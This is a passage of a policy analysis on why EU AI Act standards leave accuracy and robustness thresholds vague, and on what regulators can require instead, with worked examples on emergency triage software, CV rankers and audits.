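Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, come close to arguing that weak measurement is why the rules are vague. Engineers can check conventional software one component at a time, but they have to test most machine-learning systems as a whole, and rigorous methods for doing that are still evolving. Pouget and Zuhdi give this as the reason many AI standards concentrate on governance, transparency and human control and remain vague about technical requirements. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) makes a similar point about the lack of mature, shared methods.

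The rules don't specify which test to use or what score a system needs to pass. Weak measurement could easily explain the missing test, but setting a passing score also requires someone to decide how much error is acceptable.

### Does the argument hold?

Enforceable limits usually come with a repeatable test, as they do for bicycle helmets. The main exception is aviation, where authorities check the maker's analysis of the design because no test could confirm the limit. Engineers can't analyse a neural network that way, so a limit for AI needs a test.

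The test doesn't have to predict performance in use very well. The helmet test leaves out angled impacts, yet its limit is useful because it excludes bad helmets. Demanding much more of an AI test would hold it to a higher standard than regulators apply to other products. But a bad enough test does harm. The health software that passed over sicker Black patients could have been approved under a rule that required a minimum accuracy in predicting patients' costs.

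Many uses lack a test of even that modest quality. Lenders, employers and police, for instance, have large gaps in the records they would score their software against. In other uses, testers can measure quite well how many melanomas a detector misses or how often face recognition software confuses two strangers. Some evidence for the lack of tests is circular. Pouget and Zuhdi report that the JRC assessed eight promising AI standards and rated the maturity and detail of all of them as middling or poor, but this is evidence that standards are vague, which is what the lack of tests is supposed to explain.

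The argument is weakest where it blames vague standards on missing tests. The drafts on computer vision (prEN 18281) and robustness (ISO/IEC 24029-3) describe repeatable calculations and tests, but neither sets a limit. If weak tests were the only reason for vague standards, these drafts would include thresholds, so something else must be keeping them out.

Vague rules may also contribute to weak measurement. The EU sets accuracy limits for its border control system and requires monthly checks, which produce labelled data. Without a limit, there is less reason to pay for a test. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could not establish whether anyone is developing them.

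### Who has the authority to choose a threshold?

A threshold is partly a decision about which errors people should have to accept, and standards bodies tend to avoid such decisions. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, describe three ways these bodies could handle the value questions in the AI Act. Standards bodies could answer the questions themselves, but a technical committee has no democratic mandate to do so. They could write down existing consensus, which leaves the unresolved questions to developers and users. Laux and colleagues prefer the third approach, "ethical disclosure by default", in which standards would prescribe minimum testing, documentation and public reporting. This would give the people with the legitimacy to weigh the values in a particular place the information they need. A hospital, for example,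 could decide for itself how many false alarms it will accept to catch one more cancer.

Pouget and Zuhdi found the same reluctance at CEN and CENELEC, where standard setters did not want to set thresholds for risks to fundamental rights because they felt they lacked the expertise and the authority to interpret the law. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, and the digital rights network EDRi agree that such decisions belong in the democratic process. But lawmakers have already handed many of these questions to the standards bodies, as *Standardised bias?* points out for the assessment of bias. The drafters of the standards are in turn leaving the decision to providers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, predicted in 2023 that neither the Act nor the standards would settle the hard legal and political questions.

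If value judgments are the obstacle, thresholds should be missing even where measurement is easy. The gap between the average scores that a CV ranker gives to men and to women is easy to measure, because a tester can calculate it from the software's outputs without knowing who would do the job well. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest, purely as an illustration, that the Commission could treat a consistent gap of 20% as a reason to investigate, but the Act contains no such figure. This is decent evidence for the value explanation, although interpreting the gap is still a measurement problem, because the outputs alone can't show whether the two groups were equally qualified.

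Committees can still set limits that depend on value judgments. A standards committee set the 250 g limit for helmets, which also rests on a judgment about acceptable risk. Judgments about rights may be harder for committees, which have long experience with physical injury but almost none with rights. *Bias baked in* (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2025) cites the academics Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, who observe that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. So the need for value judgments explains vague rules for hiring software better than it does for melanoma detectors.

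### One text for every sector

Tamponi and colleagues trace the vagueness about robustness to the Act's "horizontal" approach, which sets the same general duties for all high-risk systems. No single figure could suit both software that marks exams and software that finds tumours. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, likewise argues that the variety of uses makes it hard to set absolute thresholds or specific metrics. This variety is a good explanation for the abstract wording of Article 15, which would be necessary even if testers could measure performance perfectly in every use.

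The Act's breadth is a weaker explanation for vague standards, because a general law can have specific texts under it. EU law on diagnostic tests covers a very wide range of products, but the Commission has adopted a detailed specification for some of them, including tests for HIV and SARS-CoV-2. According to Pouget and Zuhdi, this specification sets the number of experiments, whether experts or laypeople should carry out the test, the metrics to record and the thresholds to exceed. The Commission's request for AI standards also allows for sector-specific specifications where appropriate, and the Act does not rule out a similar text for melanoma detectors.

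The logging draft shows that scope has its own effect on how vague the rules are. Anyone can count days, so weak measurement can't explain why the draft sets no universal retention period. However, Article 19 of the Act sets a minimum of six months. Lawmakers were willing to combine "appropriate" with a number for something easy to count, but they didn't do so for accuracy.

### The dispute over company influence

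Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, blames the companies that help write the standards. It searched online, mostly on LinkedIn, and identified 143 people involved in JTC 21. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55%. Another 16% came from academia and think tanks, and 9% from civil society. A multinational can be represented several times by joining the national standards bodies of several countries. One anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made very similar points and turned out to have the same line manager.

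The group argues that large technology companies use this weight to get light standards that are hard to enforce. Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chair, told the group that many participants prefer standards on best practice to enforceable requirements. The group's most detailed example is the quality management standard. According to its sources, large US companies pushed for JTC 21 to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and the dispute delayed the work by more than a year. The European Commission later ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, partly because it treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is about risk to people. The ruling supports the objection to the standard's content, but the account of the companies' behaviour rests largely on interviews.

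The Commission gave a different count in its reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a questionnaire launched within JTC 21 in March 2025, which indicated that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Both counts could be accurate. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify only 143 of the more than 200 experts, and company employees may be more likely to advertise their role. Some consultants may have described themselves as independents in the questionnaire. Neither count shows who does the drafting. An officer on one national committee told the campaign group that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the text.

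The Commission also defended industry's role, arguing that drafting a technical specification takes technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the result. It added that the EU funds groups outside industry and pays an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 to ETUC for all their work on standards.

A corporate majority on the committee wouldn't prove that companies caused the vagueness about accuracy. Corporate Europe Observatory notes that industry has historically dominated standards bodies, and those bodies wrote precise limits for helmets and blood sugar meters. It would be stronger evidence if an early draft had an accuracy limit and the committee removed it after companies objected. Outsiders can't check, because CEN and CENELEC don't release working documents. Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint asked the Commission to get those documents and the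 minutes published, along with the experts' affiliations and the consultants' clients.

The Commission answered that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. It argued that the 2024 court ruling on access to finished standards therefore doesn't cover drafts and minutes, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In a letter of 30 April 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the court had taken no position on such documents and asked what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

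The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration by the Commission. The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it meaningfully reviews finished standards before approving them. Anjinho nevertheless sided with the campaign group on openness, encouraging the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures, and made a series of suggestions. The news release of 27 November, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), led with that request. The decision doesn't settle whether companies weakened any particular text.

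### Deadlines and legal review

A committee that is late has a reason to leave hard questions open. The drafters may need new data to defend a threshold, and the trial of software for diabetic eye damage took 900 patients to support the targets for one product. If the provider has to justify its own threshold instead, the committee only needs to agree on the wording. At JTC 21's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, the Commission stressed how urgent the overdue standards were, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. But the Act's deadlines can't explain every such clause, because ISO/IEC 24029-3 also leaves the threshold to the provider, and ISO and IEC didn't write it to meet those deadlines.

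The Commission plans to assess finished standards with a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts against these criteria in February 2025, one of the main problems was the level of detail in the technical requirements, so the reviewers were asking for more precision.

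However, under the same checklist, drafters should avoid interpreting legal requirements, and a clause stating what recall counts as "appropriate" comes close to interpreting one. A cautious drafter may try to satisfy both criteria by prescribing a procedure, which an auditor can verify even if it produces a poor threshold. This can only be part of the explanation, since many standards with numerical limits have passed legal review in other fields.

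### Cases that separate the explanations

If weak measurement were the only reason the rules are vague, they would set numerical limits for well-measured uses but not for badly measured ones. The table sorts some cases from earlier sections.

| | A rule contains a number | No general rule contains a number |
|---|---|---|
| Good test | Matching faces at the border; blood sugar monitors; braking for a car that cuts in | Injury crashes of driverless cars; software that detects diabetic eye damage |
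| Poor or impractical test | Catastrophic aircraft failures; deaths per hour of automated driving (indicative only) | Hiring; bail; policing |

Most of the cases in the top left and bottom right fit the measurement explanation and its two rivals equally well. Matching a traveller to a passport photograph is easy to test, is a single narrow task, and raises fairly mild value conflicts, because an officer can check anyone the software rejects. Hiring software is hard to test, varies from job to job, and affects people's rights. All three explanations therefore predict that the rules will set a number for border checks but not for hiring.

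The other two cells are more informative. Researchers can now measure how often driverless cars injure people, but the draft UN regulation sets no maximum crash rate, so a good test is not enough to produce a limit. The aviation limit shows that a limit can also exist without a test that confirms it. These are a few selected cases, so they can't show how much each cause contributes overall.

Weak measurement is the best explanation for the lack of a prescribed accuracy test for systems that judge people, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. It explains much less of the vagueness about medical images, where good metrics exist but nobody has decided how much error is acceptable for each use. The general scope of the texts and the drafters' reluctance to make that decision are better explanations there. The evidence that companies influenced the rules is strongest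 for quality management, and their influence on the accuracy rules remains unproven.

Future drafts could change this verdict. A useful test would be a European standard for one well-measured high-risk use, such as searching for faces in the street. If the drafters still left the threshold to the provider, broad scope and weak measurement would no longer be good explanations. The likely reasons would be value judgments or pressure from companies, and the committee's comments and minutes could help distinguish between them.

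### What happens when standards are vague?

The high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027, so nobody has yet been able to observe how vague standards affect compliance with them. Lawmakers' postponement of the rules is a documented effect of late standards, not vague ones. Beyond that, there are only predictions and some parallels from elsewhere.

The best-supported prediction is that providers will choose flattering metrics. The skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate and the industry comparison of health software based on its cost predictions show what companies report when they can choose. A provider can also keep the same metric, test repeatedly and report only the best result. Suppose a detector's true recall is 85%, and its maker tests it on five separate sets of 200 melanomas. The chance that at least one set gives a recall of 88% or more is about even, and under a vague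 standard the maker may not have to report the other four. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect a subtler problem. Researchers usually test models to compare them with each other, and providers may do the same instead of testing whether a system is good enough for its use.

Assessors may also reach different verdicts on the same evidence, for instance if one requires only the score to meet a minimum and another requires the whole confidence interval to meet it. Pouget and Zuhdi predicted that enforcement would be inconsistent for this kind of reason. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no guidelines or case law on what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is, so assessors have little to help them reach consistent verdicts.

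The cost would probably fall more heavily on small firms, because interpreting the law costs about the same however many customers a firm has. If legal and statistical advice costs €60,000, a firm with 20 customers pays €3,000 per customer, and one with 2,000 pays €30. Pouget and Zuhdi say that unclear rules and compliance costs under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, hurt small and medium-sized firms disproportionately. The comparison is reasonable, although the two laws require different things.

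The last concern is that buyers will read a formal pass as proof of safety. A product that meets EU requirements carries a CE mark, and a provider can get one by following the steps in a standard. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standardisation for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could "tick all the boxes" and the harm might remain. Hallensleben also acknowledged that standards focused on process make outcomes harder to enforce. Nobody has shown how employers or hospitals will interpret the mark on an AI system, but if the provider chose the threshold, they will learn little from the mark about how often the system is wrong.

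### The case for open wording

Open wording also has advantages. Schnurr notes that flexibility can be seen as essential for a law that covers so many uses and a technology that changes so quickly, while warning in the same passage that ambiguity brings uncertainty, inconsistency and cost. (Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported or contributed to the project, as were two public regulators, but none is responsible for its conclusions.)

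The strongest of these advantages is that open wording avoids setting limits prematurely. A minimum score on SWE-bench Verified, for example, would have been premature in 2024. A limit can also become too lax as technology improves, but it still excludes the worst products, as the EU's limit for face matching at the border does, and regulators can tighten it, as NIST did with its false match limit for logins. The risk that limits become outdated is therefore a stronger reason to put them in documents that can be changed quickly than to leave them out.

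Developers can game either approach. They can tune their systems to a fixed public test such as AutoAttack, or, if the rule leaves the test open, choose one that favors their system. Which is worse depends on the fixed test. A hidden set of photographs like NIST's is hard to game, but a public benchmark whose answers have leaked may be worse than no fixed test.

Most of these arguments justify an abstract law better than they justify abstract standards, because experts can update standards without changing the law. If the standards are abstract too, the provider will have to choose the threshold. The EU's approach to product law also limits how abstract the law's wording may be. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain, essential requirements should be precise enough for providers and authorities to assess compliance even when no standard exists. For a CV ranker, "an appropriate level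 of accuracy" doesn't meet that condition.

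## What can regulators require while the methods are weak?

A regulator that can't say how accurate software for ranking CVs must be can still make the provider disclose how it tested the software, require the software to do at least as well as recruiters, or prescribe a procedure for finding and fixing mistakes. It can also control how quickly the software reaches the market. Most of these options still depend on some measurement, though usually less than a fixed accuracy requirement would.

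### Disclosure

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what providers of high-risk systems must already include in their technical documentation. The list includes the metrics and why they suit the system, the main characteristics of the test data, accuracy for particular groups of people, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible staff. It doesn't mention error bars or the number of cases in each group. A provider could therefore report 100% recall for patients with dark skin and leave out that the test contained only two melanomas from such patients.

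The documentation is also mainly for authorities and assessors. An employer that buys a CV ranker gets the instructions for use, which Schnurr notes may be less detailed. The easiest improvement would be to require three more figures with every declared score: the number of cases, the confidence interval, and how common the condition was in the test data. This would add almost no work, because anyone who has calculated the score already has these figures.

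Some evidence suggests that publishing error rates by group changes what companies do. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of three companies' software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph, split by sex and skin tone. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* and found that all three companies had reduced their error rates on darker-skinned women, by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, misclassified 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women. The three companies knew which test to prepare for, so their gains may overstate how much the software improved outside that test, but the difference between them and the two unaudited companies is hard to explain without the publicity.

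Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool falls under the law, so the researchers couldn't tell which of the others were breaking it. A disclosure duty needs a clear scope and a public register so that regulators can tell when a missing report is a violation.

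### No worse than current practice

In a paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, Schnurr proposes a general minimum for "appropriate" accuracy. An AI system must at least match the average accuracy of the people who do the task now. If a conventional technical system already does the task better than people, the AI system must match that instead. Other AI systems raise the minimum only once their accuracy has been available for a reasonable time and is no longer exceptional, so that one outstanding product doesn't immediately make all its competitors illegal.

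Meeting the floor could give the provider a presumption of conformity. If a system fell below it, the provider could still sell the system by proving that another benefit to society outweighs the lower accuracy. Schnurr also considers a stricter rule, under which AI would have to beat current practice to make up for risks such as opacity, but rejects it, partly because the Act refers to the state of the art and not to an improvement on it.

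This is a good proposal for tasks with a usable ground truth. Nobody has to defend a number such as 90%, and the test accounts for how hard the cases are, as long as people and software get the same ones. But it has three weaknesses.

Current practice may be poor. If recruiters are little better than chance, software that is little better than chance will pass.

A minimum standard based on human performance can also fall once people start using AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked at four Polish clinics that had begun to use AI in some examinations. In examinations without AI, the share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may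 have caused part of the fall. Still, a regulator that wants a stable standard should measure human performance before AI is introduced and keep using that figure.

The third weakness is the fallback for cases where nobody can measure accuracy. Schnurr suggests that accuracy should then be high enough "to avoid causing risks" to the intended users, judged case by case. Any system that makes mistakes causes some risk, so every system would fail this test if it were read literally. The test also protects the wrong people in hiring, where the employer is the user but the applicant is at risk.

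### Process duties and safety cases

A process duty requires the provider to take certain steps rather than achieve a certain result. Much of the AI Act works this way. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* compares the Act's risk management rules to a principle from industrial safety, under which a company must reduce risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

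Suppose a hospital could pay €60,000 a year for a second nurse to check the patients its software ranks as least urgent. If the check catches 12 emergencies a year, each costs €5,000 to catch, and skipping the check would be hard to defend. If it catches one in ten years, the cost is €600,000, and reasonable people could disagree about whether to pay it. An inspector can ask to see this calculation, but it requires an estimate of how many emergencies the software misses, so the process duty doesn't remove the need to measure.

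Regulators can go further and require a safety case, the structured argument that the draft UN rules on automated driving call for. The provider makes a claim ("the software does not delay emergency care"), divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. The format suits AI because it can combine test scores with other evidence, such as a manual backup, and lets a reviewer see which claims have no support.

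Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. It is hard to tell how much this helped, because major accidents are rare and other rules changed at the same time. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Nancy Leveson (2011) complains that safety cases have seldom been carefully compared with other approaches. Leveson also warns that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is, which is a form of confirmation bias.

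The Nimrod disaster is the standard example of a bad safety case. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the aircraft's recent safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and the people involved had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe.

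Surgical checklists have been studied with better statistics, and the results suggest a similar problem. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) introduced a checklist in eight hospitals worldwide, and deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. When Ontario, Canada, pushed all its hospitals to adopt checklists, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) found that deaths in 101 hospitals went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that chance could explain. Ontario's hospitals started from a lower death rate, which left less room for improvement. Still, the most likely lesson is that a procedure helps much more when staff use it to find problems than when they only have to report that they used it.

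### The American laws on frontier developers

Three US states have passed laws that require developers of the most capable general models to disclose information and follow certain procedures. These laws address catastrophic harm rather than the accuracy of tools such as CV rankers, but they show how a legislature can regulate a risk that nobody can measure well.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*,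 describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

California can fine a developer that breaks its own published framework, even though the developer chooses what the framework contains, including the risk levels it will accept. European authorities could apply the same approach to declared accuracy. If a provider declares a recall of 90% and customers' records show 75%, an authority can see that something is wrong without knowing what level is "appropriate". This only works if the declaration states the metric and the conditions precisely enough for someone to contradict it. It also gives a cautious provider a reason to declare a low figure.

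California and New York rely largely on the state to discover when a developer has broken its promises. Illinois adds an auditor, which helps only if the auditor is willing to report bad news. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on auditors' honesty in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and re-checked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories then polluted less. Under the AI Act, providers that need an outside assessor generally choose and pay it themselves, as the Gujarat factories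 normally did.

### One requirement, written three ways

The AI Act lists software that prioritises emergency patients as high-risk. Suppose one such system reads the vital signs and notes that a nurse enters when a patient arrives, and flags the patients who need a doctor immediately. The hospital sees 1,200 such patients a year. To create a ground truth, emergency doctors later read each patient's full record without seeing what the software or the nurse decided.

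Regulators can require a fixed level of performance. For example, a system might have to flag at least 90% of urgent patients, with the whole 95% confidence interval above that level, and no more than 15% of other patients. Suppose an inspector runs the software on 400 urgent cases that the provider has never seen and a sample of other patients. It flags 376 of the urgent cases, or 94%, with an interval from about 91% to 96%. If its false alarms are also within the limit, it passes.

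**A relative limit.** "The system must not miss more urgent patients than the hospital's nurses do, within a margin of two percentage points." The inspector now compares the software with the nurses' own decisions on the same 400 patients:

| | Software flagged | Software missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse flagged | 364 | 20 |
| Nurse missed | 12 | 4 |

The nurses caught 384 patients (96%), so the software is two percentage points worse. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 4.8 points worse to 0.8 points better, so the test does not establish whether the software, which passed the first rule, is within the margin. The rule must say who has to prove this, because the verdict depends on it. If the provider has to prove that the software is within the margin, the test must be much larger. Even software exactly as good as the nurses, and disagreeing with them as often as in the table, would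 need about 1,570 urgent patients, or 16 months of cases at this hospital, for an 80% chance of passing.

The table also shows that the inspector may be comparing the wrong things. If the hospital immediately treats everyone either the nurse or the software flags, it catches 396 of the 400, or 99%, but raises more false alarms. If the nurses start to defer to the software, the hospital catches 94%. The rule should therefore apply to the nurses and the software working together, as the hospital plans to use them.

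A process duty could read, "The provider must list the ways in which the system could miss an urgent patient, test each one, and set a level of misses at which the hospital stops using the system. The hospital must review missed patients every month." An inspector can check whether the list covers small children, whose normal heart rate is higher than an adult's, and whether anyone tested what happens when a monitor fails. The best check is to pick 20 missed patients from the hospital's records and see whether all 20 appear in the monthly reviews.

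| Version | What the inspector can establish | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Whether the score on hidden cases is above the limit | The software passes but is worse than the nurses |
| Relative limit | Whether the software matches the nurses on the same cases | The nurses are poor, or the test is too small to decide |
| Process duty | Whether staff looked for failures and acted on them | The software misses 30% of urgent patients and the paperwork is in order |

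The process duty is the only version that would reveal an untested monitor failure, but it is the weakest at showing whether the software is good enough. A hospital could combine it with either of the other versions, since all three use the same reviewed records. A CV ranker has no equivalent records, and the process duty is the only version an inspector could fully enforce there.

### Trials, staged release and monitoring

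A hospital can begin by running the software without showing staff its output. The predictions then can't change anyone's treatment, so they don't distort the outcomes used to score them. The hospital can next use the software in one department, and later in the rest, with a rule for when to return to an earlier stage.

EU law allows such trials in two settings. The first is a regulatory sandbox, a controlled environment in which a provider tests a system under an authority's supervision. The European Parliament and Council gave member states until 2 August 2027 to have at least one sandbox running, only four months before the rules for Annex III systems apply. The second is testing in real conditions outside a sandbox. The amended Act extends this option from Annex III systems to products such as medical devices, and lets member states allow it for cars and aircraft. Digital Policy Alert's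 *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* dates the change to 2 August 2026.

Under Article 60, tests outside a sandbox may last six months and be extended once for another six. The example hospital sees about 600 urgent patients in six months, so three hospitals together could settle the comparison with the nurses. Six months is far too short for a lender, whose customers may take years to default, or for an employer that wants to know who does the job well.

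Sandboxes can produce guidance as well as test results. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), drew on a pilot sandbox to write a non-binding guide to accuracy. The guide covers the choice of metrics and tests of statistical significance, includes a self-assessment questionnaire, and uses software for promoting employees as one example. It names prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for evaluating accuracy and robustness, but that number is now assigned to the draft standard on transparency.

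Software that learns or receives updates needs more than a single approval, so regulators can agree to some changes in advance. Since 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. Once the plan is approved, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Annex IV of the AI Act similarly requires providers to describe any changes they have determined in advance.

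A plan that allows updates to approved software depends on the test each update must pass. If the plan allows any update whose recall is no more than one point below the current version's, recall could fall by six points over six updates without breaking the rule. The plan should therefore require every update to be compared with the version that the authority originally approved, and tested on new cases so that the provider doesn't gradually tune the software to the test.

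Providers must also monitor their systems after release, under a written plan. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the Commission no longer has to adopt a binding template for this plan and must instead issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. The duty to monitor is unchanged, but authorities will find it harder to object to a plan that leaves something out.

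A useful plan includes a rule for when to stop using the system. The triage software normally misses about 6 of the hospital's 100 urgent patients each month. If the hospital suspends it after any month with 11 or more misses, it will do so needlessly about once in 27 months. If the miss rate doubles to 12%, the hospital has a two-in-three chance of suspending the software after the first month and about an eight-in-nine chance of doing so within two. Few safeguards take as little effort, but the rule works only because the hospital eventually learns what was wrong with every patient, including those the software did not flag. Reports of serious incidents, which the Act also requires, have the same limitation, since a wrongly rejected job applicant, for example, has no way of knowing that there is anything to report.

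### Sector standards and a shared list of methods

Tamponi and colleagues propose two layers of standards to fit the rules to each sector. A general standard would define the terms, principles and minimum evidence. Standards for each sector would list the changes that matter there, the stages of development at which they arise, and suitable tests. For triage, the changes might include a flu epidemic, a new brand of monitor and misspelt notes.

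Such lists date quickly, so Tamponi and colleagues want the European standards organisations to maintain an online repository of recommended methods and benchmarks, with their known limitations. Providers could propose new methods and report what worked. The closest existing model is a catalogue of tools and metrics run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Tamponi and colleagues judge that catalogue to be out of date and not designed around particular uses.

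The repository would help an honest provider that doesn't know where to start, but it would have little legal force. Providers' contributions would be "only informative" until the standards bodies adopted them, and a web page that changes every month can't give a presumption of conformity. Providers would also have a reason to propose tests that make their own products look good. It would be sensible to accept a test only after someone other than the proposer has repeated it and reported the result.

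Lawmakers have taken a step towards sector standards. Under an addition to Article 40, the Commission must ask the standards bodies for documents that let a manufacturer meet the AI Act and its own sector's law together. But the European Parliament and Council expect these documents to build on the AI Act's published harmonised standards, and those on accuracy and robustness don't exist yet. The addition also covers only the regulated products in Annex I, and no comparable provision requires a standard for AI used in hiring or credit.

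### Common specifications

If the standards bodies fail to produce suitable standards, the Commission can write the rules itself. Under Article 41, as the European Commission presents it, one ground is that the standards have missed their deadline, which has happened twice. The Commission must also conclude that it can't expect to publish a reference to a suitable standard within a reasonable period, which is debatable now that work on separate accuracy and robustness standards has begun. Under a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), the Commission should also consider whether a delay is due to the technical complexity of the standard before stepping in, so weak measurement methods can be an argument for waiting.

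A common specification gives the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, but a provider that departs from it must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission has to consult an advisory forum and put the text to a committee of member states. This process partly answers the objection that technical committees have no mandate to decide how many missed patients are acceptable. The detailed EU specification for HIV and other diagnostic tests shows that the Commission can set numerical requirements when it has the expertise.

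The main risk is that a hurried specification sets a poor test for every provider in Europe. Its thresholds also may not last, because the Commission must repeal the specification once it publishes a reference to a harmonised standard on the same requirement, even if that standard leaves the threshold to the provider. The best candidates for a specification are therefore narrow uses with good data, such as emergency triage or detecting melanoma, where a mistake in the specification would soon show up in the records.

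In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law on standardisation that may soon give it more room to act. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists uncertainty about the legal status of standards and slow adaptation to software among the reasons for the proposal. According to *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026), the law would clarify when the Commission can use common specifications, let companies use interim results of standards work to support conformity, and cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. Parliament and the Council still have to agree, so the law is unlikely to help with the December 2027 deadline.

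### Paying for better measurement

All of these options work better with better tests, and Article 15(2) asks the Commission to encourage their development. This has produced few results so far. When the European Parliament and Council amended the Act in 2026, they set dates for sandboxes, guidance on monitoring and guidelines on regulated products, but none for benchmarks.

The EU funds four testing and experimentation facilities for AI, which cover health care, farming, manufacturing and cities. They opened in 2023 with a combined budget of more than €220 million. They predate the AI Act and mainly help companies try out their products. None specialises in hiring, credit or policing, where methods are weakest.

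National metrology institutes have begun to work on AI as well. France's LNE evaluates AI systems and certifies the processes by which companies develop them. Germany's PTB released PTB-XL, a public collection of more than 21,000 heart recordings from nearly 19,000 patients. Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2020) divided the collection into ten parts, keeping each patient's recordings in the same part to prevent the kind of leakage found in skin cancer images, and reserved the two parts with the most carefully checked labels for validation and testing. Using the same division lets laboratories compare their results, but anyone can download the answers, and the recordings date from the 1980s and 1990s. A regulator would need newer, secret cases, like the photographs that NIST uses to test face recognition.

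Such a collection need not be expensive. If three doctors each spent ten minutes on the records of 1,600 urgent and 1,600 other emergency patients, the work would take 1,600 hours and cost €160,000 at €100 an hour. Finding the cases, protecting patients' privacy and replacing the set regularly would cost more, perhaps several times as much, but the doctors' time is less than a thousandth of the budget for the four facilities. Hiring would instead require employers willing to take on some applicants they would otherwise reject.
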